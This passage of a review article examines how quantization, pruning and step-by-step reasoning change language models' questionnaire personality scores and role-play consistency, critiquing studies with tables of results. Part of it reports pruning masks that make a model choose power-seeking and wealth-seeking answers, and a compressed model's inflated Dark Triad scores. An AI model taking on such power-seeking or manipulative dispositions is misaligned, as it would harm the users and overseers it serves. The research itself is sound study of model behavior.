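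They also mixed an intermediate layer back into the final answer, giving it 5 to 40 times the weight of the last layer. LLaMA 3.1 8B at 16 bits then drifted through several types, but its type stayed the same when its prompt described it as an ENFJ. At these weights the intermediate layer mostly determines the answer, so the drift has little bearing on ordinary use. But the ENFJ result suggests that a persona prompt widens the margins when it agrees with what the model would have answered anyway.

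### Assigned types at 16, 4 and 2 bits

The researchers also told each version to be a human of each of the 16 types, described that type's strengths, typical careers and behavior under stress, and checked which type the test returned. LLaMA 3.1 8B adopted 7 of the 16 types at full precision, 9 with GPTQ, 8 with AWQ and 5 at 2 bits. Both 4-bit versions gave the same result as the original for 13 of the 16 instructions, and the 2-bit version did so for 11.

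Agreement with the original isn't the same as success. When the prompt asked for an INFJ, all four versions came out as ENFJ, which counts as perfect agreement and as four failures. The small gains at 4 bits shouldn't be taken as an improvement either, as they amount to one or two types out of 16. The same goes for the loss of two types at 2 bits, if LLaMA 3.1 8B were the only evidence. The other models make the picture clearer:

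| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits, GPTQ | 4 bits, AWQ | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 7 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 13 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1 | 9 | 10 | 2 |

Across the four smaller models, the original versions adopted 39 of 64 assigned types. The 4-bit GPTQ versions also adopted 39 and the 4-bit AWQ versions 37, but the 2-bit versions adopted only 8.

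The number of bits may not fully explain the result. According to the paper's list of models, both 2-bit LLaMA versions were made using AQLM with PV-tuning, which trains the compressed model further to repair damage from compression. The 2-bit Mistral and Qwen versions were made using GPTQ or a variant of it. Only the LLaMA versions still adopted more than two types. The extra training or something about LLaMA could be responsible, but the experiment can't separate them because the two always occurred together.

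Fu and colleagues did not test a 3-bit version, so it is also unclear whether the damage between 4 and 2 bits builds up gradually or sets in suddenly. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, criticize earlier work on bias for comparing the original model with only one compressed version, which can't distinguish these possibilities. They tested three models at five precisions from 16 down to 3 bits.

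### Robust or disobedient

The two largest original models scored as ENFJ whichever type the prompt assigned. Fu and colleagues describe this as robustness to prompt variation and say that quantization degrades it. But Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B also scored as ENFJ under all 16 instructions when quantized to 2 bits, and the researchers describe that same pattern as a failure to follow the prompt.

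Disobedience seems the better description in both cases. An instruction to answer as a quiet, practical ISTP is meant to change the answers, unlike an earlier chat about chess, so a model that still comes out as an outgoing, idealistic ENFJ has ignored it. A company that wanted a model with a fixed character that users couldn't change would welcome this result, but it would need to know that the model was maintaining a character. Sixteen identical types don't establish this, because a model that always picked the first option, "Agree", would also get ENFJ sixteen times.

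Even stranger, the two largest models recovered at 4 bits, with LLaMA 3.1 70B going from 1 adopted type to 12 and Qwen2.5 72B from 1 to 9 or 10. Rounding errors are unlikely to give a model an ability it lacked, and it also seems unlikely that the smaller originals had the ability, the two largest lacked it, and these two regained it after losing three quarters of their bits. PERSIST included both of these large models, and its persona prompts moved the average trait scores in the expected directions. A difference in how the researchers ran the two largest originals, perhaps in how the persona text reached them, would explain the pattern at least as well as an effect of size. The individual answers would probably settle the matter, since a model that ignores its persona would answer the reverse-coded items differently from one that always picks "A".

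### Very small models and role-play agents

A finer scale than 16 types can reveal smaller changes. *Precision Shapes Personality* (2025) reports how five models with fewer than a billion parameters scored on TRAIT, the benchmark of everyday scenarios with scores from 0 to 100. The scores shifted most with Normal Float, a 4-bit format that packs its 16 values more densely near zero, where most weights lie. They shifted less with an 8-bit format and least with 16-bit formats other than the original. Extraversion, conscientiousness and narcissism moved more than openness and Machiavellianism.

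The formats fall in the order expected from the rounding example. It is harder to explain why some traits moved more than others. The models' top answers may have had narrower leads on those questions, and the probabilities that TRAIT records could show whether they did. Models this small are popular for phones and other devices with little memory, but they are a special case because they can struggle even to follow the question.

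The same devices motivated an earlier study, *Investigating the Personality Consistency in Quantized Role-Playing Dialogue Agents*, in which Wang, Fashandi and Ferreira (2024) assigned Big Five personalities to quantized models and tracked those personalities over several turns of conversation. They used the models' self-assessments, a high-or-low index for each trait and an analysis of the language in stories the models wrote. The assigned personalities were inconsistent, so they proposed Think2, a method that doesn't change the model's weights, and reported that it kept the traits consistent.

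If a method can restore a character without changing the weights, compression did not erase the model's ability to play it. Compression may not have been the main cause of the problem either, since Kovač and colleagues' Tolkien experiment showed that full-precision models from the same period were also poor at keeping characters distinct.

### A preregistered test of behavior

Questionnaires and scenarios don't show whether quantization changes how a model behaves over a conversation. In August 2026 an independent researcher began a series of experiments on this, and published the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. The researcher wanted to know whether compression affects behavior that might matter for a model's welfare. The experiments measured how readily a model leaves an unpleasant conversation and how frustrated its replies sound when a user keeps rejecting its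 work. Both measures can also serve as tests of a disposition. The main model tested was Qwen3-4B, at 16, 8, 4 and 3 bits, using plain round-to-nearest quantization.

The 3-bit version's perplexity on ordinary text was 511, compared with 18 for the original, and about a third of its conversations were unusable. For this model and this method, quality dropped sharply between 4 and 3 bits.

In the first experiment, the model could end the conversation in any of 154 scenarios, and the researcher ran each scenario ten times at each precision. The main prediction, that the average rate of leaving would change, failed at both 8 and 4 bits. But at 4 bits, the usual outcome flipped in 32% of the scenarios, with the model now leaving where it had mostly stayed or the reverse. Random variation between runs would have produced about 13%. At 8 bits the flips were no more frequent than chance. This is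 the pattern that Hua and colleagues found in answers about social bias, this time in a choice made during a conversation. (A second small model, SmolLM3, did leave more often after 4-bit round-to-nearest, by six percentage points, but not after 4-bit AWQ.)

The second experiment used fresh conversations in which the user rejected the model's work six times. Another model rated how frustrated the replies sounded on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating rose by 1.36 points at 4 bits and hardly at all at 8 bits. About half of the rise was associated with longer and more repetitive replies, and the remaining 0.61 points were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The 4-bit model may therefore have sounded upset more readily, or it may have become more long-winded, which the rating model scored as frustration.

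In the first experiment, the ratings also seemed to vary more between repeated runs at 4 bits, but this difference did not appear in the second. This comparison is the closest thing here to a test of whether quantization reduces stability within a single model, and it showed no reduction, at least on this measure.

Simple classifiers trained to detect signs of distress in the original model's internal activity worked almost as well on the 8-bit and 4-bit versions, so compression had largely preserved the relevant patterns. But during the conversations, the 4-bit model's activity moved away from the region associated with the default assistant persona. About a third of this shift remained when both versions processed identical text, and the rest appeared only when the 4-bit model was processing its own replies.

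That suggests how small rounding errors could grow. A changed word becomes part of the input for the next word, and a slightly more apologetic reply becomes part of the input for the next reply. After six rejections, the two versions are in noticeably different conversations. A questionnaire with one-letter answers can't detect this. The evidence comes from one model with 4 billion parameters and the crudest method of rounding, so the effect may differ in size in the large models most people use.

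### Whether compression steadies a trait

The 2-bit models that returned ENFJ under every instruction come closest to the hoped-for result, in which compression leaves only a model's strongest habits. Their constant answer may reflect a character that instructions can no longer change after compression, or only a preference for the first option, which is not a personality trait. In either case, compression added nothing that the original model lacked.

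Compression to 8 bits preserves nearly everything that these studies measured. Compression to 4 bits mostly preserves averages and broad types, but it disturbs individual answers and choices where the original model gave no option a much higher probability than the others. The original would probably also have changed its answers to these items if they had been reordered or reworded. If so, quantization is another way to expose an instability that was already there. Running PERSIST's 250 question orders on a 16-bit model and its 4-bit version would test this. The statements with the largest standard deviations in the original should be the ones whose usual rating changes after compression.

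## Pruning: removing weights from a model

Pruning sets some weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged, whereas quantization stores every weight a little inaccurately. In one recent study, pruned models played characters much worse than the originals. In another, pruning made models take on a character without any persona prompt. The two studies used similar pruning methods but very different text to choose which weights to remove.

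### Choosing the weights

Take a row of eight weights. The model multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the products. If every input is 1, the output is simply the sum of the weights:

| | Weights 1–4 | Weights 5–8 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, −0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.1, −0.2, 0.05, 0.3 | 1.55 |
| Unstructured, half removed | 0.9, −0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.30 |
| 2:4, half removed | 0.9, −0.7, 0, 0 | 0, −0.2, 0, 0.3 | 0.30 |

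*Unstructured pruning* can put the zeros anywhere, so here it keeps the four largest weights, ignoring their signs. *2:4 pruning* must keep exactly two weights in each group of four, so it drops 0.6 and 0.5 from the first group, although both are larger than either weight it keeps in the second. The regular pattern lets suitable graphics cards skip the zeros and run faster, but in this example the output is much further from the original.

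Practical methods also look at the inputs. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest scores. SparseGPT looks for pruned weights *W̃* that keep a layer's output close to that of the original weights *W*, by minimizing

‖*WX* − *W̃X*‖²,

where *X* stands for the inputs that a sample of text produces in that layer. This sample, the *calibration text*, matters because a weight that the text hardly uses will look dispensable. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, found that suitable calibration text could improve the reasoning of pruned models by up to 50% in relative terms.

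### Role-playing after general-purpose pruning

In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how compression affects a range of abilities, including playing a character. They started with six tuned models of 7 to 70 billion parameters: three from the Qwen2.5 family, two from Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Including the compressed versions, they tested more than 35 models. They used 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ versions that others had already released, and quantized the originals themselves with BitsAndBytes, a third 4-bit method. They also used SparseGPT to remove half of the weights in the main layers, in both patterns. Their calibration text was general instructions and answers.

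They measured role-playing with CharacterEval, a set of 1,785 Chinese dialogues featuring 77 characters from novels and scripts. A separate trained model scores the replies. *CPO* (2025), a paper on training models to role-play, describes CharacterEval as a test of single utterances. CharacterEval's "multi-turn consistency" score therefore seems to reflect how well a reply fits the preceding dialogue rather than how long a model can stay in character.

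Ning and colleagues divided each compressed model's score by its original's, so a *retention* of 1 means no loss. They report retention averaged over both kinds of pruning and over all compression methods. The other columns here come from averaging the ratios of the individual scores they published:

| Measure | 4-bit quantization | Unstructured pruning | 2:4 pruning | Both kinds of pruning | All methods |
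|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona behavior | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Multi-turn consistency | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

The average over all methods includes the pruned models, so it makes quantization look more harmful than it was. Quantization to 4 bits worsened each measure by only about 2%.

One quantized model, the AWQ version of Qwen2.5 32B, is an exception. It kept its average score for character consistency, but its score for communication skills fell from 3.61 to 2.48 and its score for varied expression fell from 2.65 to 1.95, while its score for human-likeness rose. Ning and colleagues take this as evidence that compression redistributes abilities, but a problem with that particular version is at least as likely, since no other 4-bit version shows a similar pattern.

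The pruned models' losses are too large and too consistent to dismiss in this way, but they aren't specific to character. Pruning reduced fluency and coherence to 0.81 of their original levels, nearly as much as it reduced persona behavior, which fell to 0.75. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84% of a set of school math problems before 2:4 pruning and 12% afterwards. A model this impaired would struggle with any role, including that of an assistant.

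A persona prompt is an instruction, and pruning makes models worse at following instructions. Von Rad and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B kept 88% of its original score on an instruction-following test after unstructured pruning with SparseGPT, but only 52% after 2:4 pruning. Some of the loss of character after pruning may therefore occur because the model follows the persona prompt less well.

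Ning and colleagues conclude that compression makes a model's portrayal of a character less distinctive before the model loses the basic facts of the role. In support of this, the accuracy of what pruned models said about their characters held up better (0.88) than persona behavior or variety of expression (0.74). For example, a pruned model might still correctly describe a character as a proud general but write his dialogue like any other character's.

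*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) offers a possible reason for the uneven losses. Wang and Bagci damaged eight tuned models in seven ways, including pruning, quantization and random noise, and tested them on 16 tasks. Within each model, short-answer abilities failed in nearly the same order regardless of the type of damage. Abilities usually failed first when the correct answer had only a small lead over the best wrong one. Small leads also explained which answers flipped after quantization, so pruning may do the same kind of damage on a larger scale.

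In these experiments, pruning damaged the ability to write an answer more readily than the ability to choose one from a list. If the same applies to characters, a questionnaire with fixed options could miss damage that shows up in dialogue. But the shared order didn't hold reliably for long-form tasks such as code and multi-step reasoning, so it is uncertain whether it extends to role-play.

### A sudden rise in dark traits

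Ning and colleagues also gave the models 13 psychological questionnaires covering personality, relationships, motivation and emotional abilities. These came from PsychoBench, a collection that Huang, Wang and colleagues assembled for testing language models (*Who is ChatGPT?*, 2023). One of them, the Dark Triad Dirty Dozen, measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy with four statements each. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 9, and the score is the average.

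The original Llama 3.1 70B scored 2.0 for Machiavellianism and 2.8 for psychopathy. After quantization with BitsAndBytes, it scored 7.4 and 7.5. The human averages in PsychoBench, from 470 American undergraduates, are 3.8 and 2.5, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.4. The quantized model's psychopathy score is more than three standard deviations above the human average.

This version still did nearly as well as the original on math problems and on a test of emotional understanding, so general damage doesn't explain the change. It is less clear that the model became more manipulative. Agreeing with any statement in the Dirty Dozen raises the score, so a strong bias toward agreement would give the same result. The model's raw answers to the reverse-coded Big Five items could show whether this happened. The published role-play results don't include this version, and no task tested whether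 it manipulated anyone.

Ning and colleagues attach a margin to each score (±0.1 for the 7.4) but don't state how many runs it is based on. Huang and colleagues had used ten runs per questionnaire, with the questions shuffled. There is a clue in Ning and colleagues' results on another questionnaire, which sorts respondents into personality types. Each model has 20 results, and in 32 of 37 cases the most common type came up exactly ten times. One would expect this if the researchers had used two question orders and repeated each ten times with almost no randomness. If so, the 20 runs contain little more information than two.

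The same arrangement would explain the strange Machiavellianism score of the GPTQ version of Llama 3.1 70B, 4.5 ± 2.8. Ten runs at about 1.7 with one question order and ten at about 7.3 with the other would produce it, and the average would describe neither group. This is only an inference from the published numbers, but it fits the finding in PERSIST (Tosato et al.) that question order changed models' ratings even at temperature 0.

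Dark-trait scores also don't rise consistently with compression. For Qwen2.5 7B, GPTQ raised psychopathy from 3.5 to 5.9, while 2:4 pruning left it at 3.5. None of DeepSeek's compressed versions scored higher than the original on Machiavellianism. PsychoBench's Love of Money Scale runs from 1 to 5, yet one DeepSeek version scored 6.2 and 6.3. Either Ning and colleagues used a different scale or they included some invalid answers, and either would make the questionnaire results harder to trust.

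### Pruned models in the middle of the scale

The 2:4 version of Llama 3.1 70B also scored higher on dark traits. Its other scores suggest a different interpretation:

| Trait | Scale | Midpoint | Original | After 2:4 pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1–5 | 3 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 1–5 | 3 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Neuroticism | 1–5 | 3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Anxiety in relationships | 1–7 | 4 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
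| Avoidance of closeness | 1–7 | 4 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Empathy | 1–7 | 4 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 1–9 | 5 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Psychopathy | 1–9 | 5 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

Every score moved towards the middle of its scale, and three went slightly past it, psychopathy the furthest. The model's answers seem to have lost their strong flattering bias and to depend little on what the items mean. This fits the profile better than an unpleasant character does, since that would produce very low scores for agreeableness and empathy.

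The type questionnaire, which gives a percentage for each of the four Myers-Briggs dimensions and for self-assurance, produced a similar result. The original Llama 3.1 70B scored far from 50% on all five, with 94.5% for extraversion and 13.5% for thinking. After unstructured pruning, all five scores were between 46% and 55%. Pruning seems to have removed most of the model's self-described character without replacing it with another.

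### When the type stays the same

A model's score on one trait can change a lot while its personality type stays the same. The original Llama 3.1 70B tested as ENFJ-A, an outgoing, idealistic, organized and self-assured type, in all 20 runs. The GPTQ version tested as ENFJ-A in 19 of 20 runs, even though its average Machiavellianism score was more than double the original's.

None of the five letters stands for honesty or ruthlessness, so a charity organizer and a con artist could both be ENFJ. As in the Myers-Briggs tests of quantized models, a letter can also stay the same when the trait it represents changes a lot. In the GPTQ version, extraversion fell from 94.5% to 62.6% and self-assurance from 91% to 61.9%, but neither letter changed.

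The BitsAndBytes version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had the highest dark-trait scores, only partly kept its personality type. It came out as ENFJ-A in ten runs and as INFJ-A in the other ten.

Before compression, each of the five smaller models split evenly between two types, so there was no single type to preserve, and the questionnaire is a poor tool for detecting what compression did to them. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, was ESTP in half of its runs and INFJ in the other half, and these types are opposites on all four Myers-Briggs dimensions.

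### Pruning towards a character

General-purpose pruning is meant to preserve the weights a model uses on the calibration text. *Persona-Pruner* (2026) describes a method that takes the desired character into account. In its example, the researchers removed a quarter of the weights in Llama 3.2 3B, then asked for advice from a character who studies law, has a South American background and supports local farmers. The model pruned for this character called the user "amiga" and chose ingredients that would help local farmers. Some models pruned by general-purpose methods ignored the character, and others got it slightly wrong, such as by making the law student a lawyer. One example can't show how often the method works, but it suggests that pruning can preserve a character.

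Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, go further and use pruning to bring out a character that the prompt doesn't mention. A subnetwork here is the set of weights that remains when the others are set to zero. Their basic method is a version of Wanda:

1. Collect text in which someone answers as the character would. The researchers used 128 sentences for each character.
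2. Run the text through the model and record the average size of each input to each layer. Call this *Aⱼ* for input *j*.
3. Score every weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input: *Sᵢⱼ* = |*wᵢⱼ*| · *Aⱼ*.
4. In each row of weights, keep those with the highest scores and mark the rest for removal. At a sparsity of 60%, this keeps 40% of each row.
5. Store the choices as a *mask*, a grid of ones and zeros, and multiply the weights by it when the model runs.

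The original weights stay on disk, so changing the character only requires another mask.

Suppose pruning can keep only one of two weights in a row, 0.5 and 0.3. On text by an introvert, their inputs average 0.2 and 0.9, so their scores are 0.10 and 0.27 and pruning keeps the second weight. On text by an extravert, the inputs average 0.8 and 0.5, so the scores are 0.40 and 0.15 and pruning keeps the first.

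The researchers also tried a score based on SparseGPT. For opposite characters, such as one that seeks power and one that rejects it, they developed a contrastive version that prioritizes weights whose inputs differ most between the two. This version also prevents the second character's mask from reusing the weights chosen for the first.

### How well the masks worked

Ye and colleagues compared their masks with a persona prompt, with a prompt that included retrieved examples of the character's answers, and with fine-tuning, which means further training on the character's text. One test asked the model to choose between two answers, one of which fitted the target behavior. These are the percentages of fitting choices for Llama 2 13B:

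| Method | Seeking power | Seeking wealth | Identifying hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 41.0 | 44.0 | 58.5 |
| Prompt with retrieved examples | 45.5 | 50.5 | 64.5 |
| Best pruning method | 56.5 | 66.0 | 96.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 64.0 | 71.0 | 97.5 |

Pruning beat both kinds of prompt, but fine-tuning beat pruning on all three behaviors. Pruning's 56.5% on power-seeking isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The scores are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 questions, and guessing on that many would typically score within about 3.5 points of 50%. Pruning's largest gain over prompting was in identifying hallucinations (last column), which is closer to a skill than to a trait.

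The comparison with prompting also isn't entirely fair. These scores come from the base version of Llama 2 13B, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions, so a persona prompt was likely to work badly. On wealth-seeking, the masks scored somewhat higher on the tuned version, at 70.5%, but Ye and colleagues don't report how well a prompt worked on that version.

They also used a Myers-Briggs questionnaire. At 60% sparsity, the SparseGPT-based masks produced the intended type for 12 of the 16 types, compared with 7 for the Wanda-based masks. Some neighboring types were hard to separate. For example, the INFJ mask tended to produce an INFP.

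A third test was also multiple choice, but instead of answering a questionnaire, the model had to pick the line that a character from a story such as *Friends* or *Sherlock* would say. For *Friends*, Llama 2 13B's accuracy was 18% with a prompt and 42% with pruning. However, the prompt results for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B are identical to two decimal places for all five stories, which looks like a copying error.

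Accuracy on *Sherlock* rose with the amount of character text, from 40% with five samples to 47% with 20 and 51% with 100. The reported accuracy with a prompt was 42%, so five samples were not enough to beat prompting.

The only free-form evidence is a handful of examples. When asked about Holmes, a model with Dr. Watson's mask generated a reply in which Watson complains about violin-playing at ungodly hours, then admits there is no one else he would rather have by his side. This is much livelier than the prompted model's reply, "Brilliant. Annoying. Both true." But hand-picked replies can't show how a model usually behaves, and the paper includes no long conversations scored for character or tasks in which a trait would have consequences.

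The researchers also didn't test stability. They used one fixed random seed and didn't report retests with reordered or reworded questions. A mask stays in place whatever the user writes, so it could keep a character steadier than a prompt does. But a masked model still processes the preceding text, which could affect its answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, raises the concern that removing so many weights could damage fluency, knowledge or reasoning in ways that broad tests miss. Ye and colleagues report a loss of at most 2.2 percentage points on two such tests. But their unpruned Llama 3 8B scored only 38% on a knowledge exam where guessing gives 25%, so pruning could not have lowered its score much. Von Rad and colleagues report that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B scored 61% before pruning and 41% after they removed half of its weights with Wanda.

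### Whether a mask produces a trait or selects one

Ye and colleagues conclude that models already contain their characters and that pruning uncovers them. The basic method only removes weights, so everything the masked model computes comes from weights learned in training.

Although pruning only removes weights, choosing which ones to remove can itself shape behavior. There are 70 ways to keep four weights in a row of eight, and a real model has millions of much longer rows. Someone who searched all those combinations for one that produced a particular answer might well find it, even if the model had never learned anything of the kind.

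This is less of a worry given how Ye and colleagues choose their masks. They measure which inputs are active while the model reads a character's words, rather than trying out masks and keeping those that give the right answers. A model could hardly respond differently to introverted and extraverted text unless it had learned something about the difference. PERSIST also showed that persona prompts can shift the self-ratings of ordinary models, so many models can play such characters without pruning.

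Another experiment indicates that removing particular weights helped to change a model's answers. Llama 3 8B normally tested as an ENFJ, and a mask turned it into an INFP. Under the mask, its answers favored Perceiving over Judging by 15 to 4. When the researchers restored the weights in one part of an early layer, the answers favored Judging by 13 to 6. Restoring a part of the attention mechanism, which carries information between tokens, had little effect. But restoring the early-layer weights in a model pruned with neutral text might also have changed its answers. Without that control, it is hard to tell whether these weights have anything to do with introversion or idealism in particular.

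Pruning therefore more plausibly selects an existing character than creates a new one. The model learned to represent many characters in training, and the calibration text determines which of them the mask favors. A stricter test would apply the same procedure to a model that had never encountered the character. If the mask still produced the character, pruning would have created it.

In both studies, compression alone doesn't give a model its character. Ning and colleagues removed half of the weights, guided by general instructions, and their models became blander. Ye and colleagues removed sometimes 60% or more, guided by a character's own words, and their models often answered more like that character. Researchers could compare the two directly by pruning the same model to the same degree with each kind of text, then giving both versions the same dialogues and shuffled questionnaires.

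## Step-by-step reasoning and staying in character

A persona prompt can select a character without any pruning, but the model may drift from that character as it writes. Reasoning before each reply could prevent this, because a model that first restates its role should contradict it less. But the reasoning may produce a different justification, and so a different answer, on each run, as Tosato and colleagues suggested for the self-ratings in PERSIST.

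Suppose a prompt tells a model to play Marta, an innkeeper who hates giving credit but is proud that she has never turned a traveler away in a storm. A traveler comes in from the snow and asks, "Can I pay you next week?" Without reasoning, the model answers like a polite assistant, "Of course, take all the time you need." If it reasons first, its reasoning may mention that Marta hates giving credit, and it replies, "Coin first, then the key." On another run, its reasoning may mention the storm instead, and it replies, "Sleep by the fire. You can chop wood in the morning." Both replies suit Marta better than the polite one, but only the second gives the traveler a bed without payment up front.

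The claim that reasoning helps a model stay in character could mean several things. The model might imitate Marta better. Its replies might vary less, so that she refuses credit in nine runs out of ten instead of six. Or her thrift might carry over to other tasks, so that a model playing her also bids cautiously at an auction. A model can have one of these without the others. For example, a model that always gave the polite reply would be perfectly consistent but a poor imitation of her. Nearly all the research on reasoning and role-play measures imitation.

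### Seventeen models with and without reasoning

Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, compared 17 models on six role-play benchmarks. Each model answered once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning. The researchers concluded that reasoning was more likely to hurt on four of the benchmarks and that it helped on the other two. Averaging the published scores within each benchmark gives these counts:

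| Benchmark | What the model does | Models that got worse | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroSS-MR | Picks the motive behind a character's decision | 16 | 1 |
| SocialBench | Answers questions about a character's knowledge, style and past conversations | 11 | 6 |
| CharacterEval | Continues a dialogue in Chinese | 10 | 7 |
| HPD | Replies as Harry Potter | 10 | 7 |
| InCharacter | Answers personality questions in an interview | 4 | 13 |
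| RoleBench | Answers general and character-specific questions | 1 | 16 |

Only two rows are lopsided enough to be convincing: the top row, which shows a negative effect, and the bottom row, which shows a positive one. InCharacter's split is noticeably less lopsided. If reasoning made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 7 would occur about 63% of the time. On CharacterEval, which Ning and colleagues also used on pruned models, the average score across the 17 models fell by less than 0.02 points.

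The two clearest results also measure different things. CroSS-MR is a multiple-choice test of whether a model understands a character, and a model could pass it without being able to write dialogue. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on average, and by 23 for Gemma 2 27B. RoleBench compares the wording of a reply with a reference answer, so a reply that is in character but differs from the reference can lose points. InCharacter is closest to a personality test, but it covers only 32 characters, so a few of them could determine whether a model's score rises or falls.

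Some of the losses may have little to do with character. On SocialBench's questions about what a character knows, Mistral 7B's score fell from 82% to 45% in English when it reasoned step by step, but rose from 66% to 68% in Chinese. If reasoning made the model worse at staying in character, we would expect both scores to fall. The English drop could instead occur because the model reasons at length and then fails to give its answer in the format the scoring software requires.

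Feng and colleagues also tested models that developers had trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, and judged them unsuitable for role-play. Four smaller models distilled from R1 all scored lower on CharacterEval than ordinary models of the same family and size. The distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, for example, scored 2.38, while its ordinary counterpart scored 2.89. But distillation changes much more than whether a model reasons. All of these models also date from early 2025 or before, so the verdict may not apply to current ones.

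### Divided attention and formal style

Feng and colleagues propose two causes for the damage. First, solving a problem while playing a role takes the model's attention away from the role. Second, reasoning tends to be orderly and formal, and this style carries over into the reply. In Marta's case, the model might weigh the risks of unsecured lending and then have her explain her payment policy.

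The researchers inferred these causes from 50 cases in each benchmark in which Qwen2.5 7B did worse with reasoning. They didn't examine cases in which reasoning had helped, where the same formality might have been just as common, and they didn't change either supposed cause to see whether the scores recovered.

The detailed CharacterEval scores offer some support for the style explanation. Human-likeness, which should drop if replies become stiff, fell in 12 of the 17 models. But style can't explain the largest losses, which were on CroSS-MR, because a multiple-choice answer has no style. Those losses could come from divided attention, or from reasoning that leads a model to abandon a correct first impression.

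Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in Character*, tested the causes more directly by training against each one. To keep Llama 3 8B's attention on the role, they trained it on thoughts that a reasoning model had written, guided by the character's emotions, experiences, standpoint and motives. To prevent the drift in style, they then trained it to prefer factual reasoning in scenes that call for analysis and more vivid reasoning in personal ones.

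The average score on CharacterBench, another role-play benchmark, fell from 3.69 to 3.60 without the style training and to 3.49 without the character-guided thoughts. However, the two parts don't correspond neatly to the causes. Removing the style training hardly changed human-likeness (from 2.78 to 2.76) and made replies slightly more engaging, while removing the character-guided thoughts lowered human-likeness to 2.30. Reasoning with the character in mind seems to matter more than matching the style of the reasoning to the scene.

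### Training a model to reason as the character

The same experiment shows how easily one can give reasoning too much of the credit. These are the average CharacterBench scores:

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary role-play data | 3.19 |
| Trained on a reasoning model's thoughts and replies | 3.57 |
| The same, with reasoning suppressed during the test | 3.49 |
| The same, with extra-long reasoning forced during the test | 3.05 |
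| Trained on in-character reasoning | 3.69 |

Training on a reasoning model's outputs raised the score by 0.38, and 0.30 of this gain remained when the model answered without reasoning, so reasoning during the test added only 0.08. Most of the improvement came from what the model had learned, perhaps because the reasoning model's replies were better than those in the ordinary data.

More reasoning was actively harmful on this benchmark. Tang and colleagues forced it by replacing the signal to stop with words such as "wait", and the score for remembering earlier parts of the conversation fell from 3.81 to 2.59. (On SocialBench, the same treatment made almost no difference to the average.)

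In *Enhancing Persona Consistency for LLMs' Role-Playing using Persona-Aware Contrastive Learning*, Ji, Lian and colleagues (2025) turned the recall argument into a procedure. Before replying, the model asks and answers five questions about the character and the conversation. For Marta, one might be "How do I feel about guests who owe me money?" The researchers then had the model write replies with and without the character description, and trained it to prefer the replies written with the description.

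With this method, Qwen 7B's average on CharacterEval rose from 2.85 to 2.94. Question-and-answer reasoning without the preference training raised it by only 0.01, and the preference training without the questions raised it by 0.04, so the two worked better together. Ten questions did no better than five. The score for a character's gestures and expressions, which the benchmark expects in brackets, fell in all five models tested, including GPT-4. Ji and colleagues suggest that describing behavior requires information about the setting that the models lacked. It is also possible that reasoning about Marta's beliefs makes a model more likely to leave out her physical actions, such as slamming the ledger shut.

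*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. Its models work out, in order, what is happening and what the other person wants, how the character would feel about it, and what the character would try to do next. With prompting alone for these steps, Llama 3.3 70B improved on both benchmarks tested, but Qwen2.5 14B's score on CharacterBench fell from 3.77 to 3.68.

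They therefore added reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies, another model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind rewards every word of a good reply equally, including stock phrases that any character could use. Xu and colleagues wanted words that depend on the character to count for more, so for each token they calculate

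*s* = *H*(without the character description) − *H*(with it),

where *H* is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Suppose that without the description, the model is equally likely to begin Marta's reply with "Of" or "Coin", and that with it, "Coin" has a probability of 0.9. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33, so *s* is about 0.37. Any token with an *s* above 0.1 or below −0.1 counts as specific to the role. It gets up to 20% more weight when the reply scores well, and up to 10% less when the reply scores badly, so that a failed attempt at Marta's voice doesn't discourage the model from trying again.

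The researchers acknowledge that the measure misses changes in word choice that leave the entropy the same. If the description moved the model from a 90% chance of "Of" to a 90% chance of "Coin", *s* would be 0, and the method would treat the word as generic even though the description had completely changed it.

They trained Qwen2.5 7B in this way with and without the reasoning steps:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained without reasoning | Trained with reasoning |
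|---|---|---|---|
| CoSER | 41.31 | 44.65 | 47.74 |
| CharacterBench | 3.64 | 3.73 | 3.75 |
| CharacterEval | 3.09 | 3.16 | 3.33 |

Reasoning helped on all three benchmarks, although the difference on CharacterBench is negligible. This reverses the direction of the earlier result, at least for one small model. Training seems necessary for the reversal, because in the same group's prompting results, a capable 14-billion-parameter model can still get worse when it is only instructed to reason in character.

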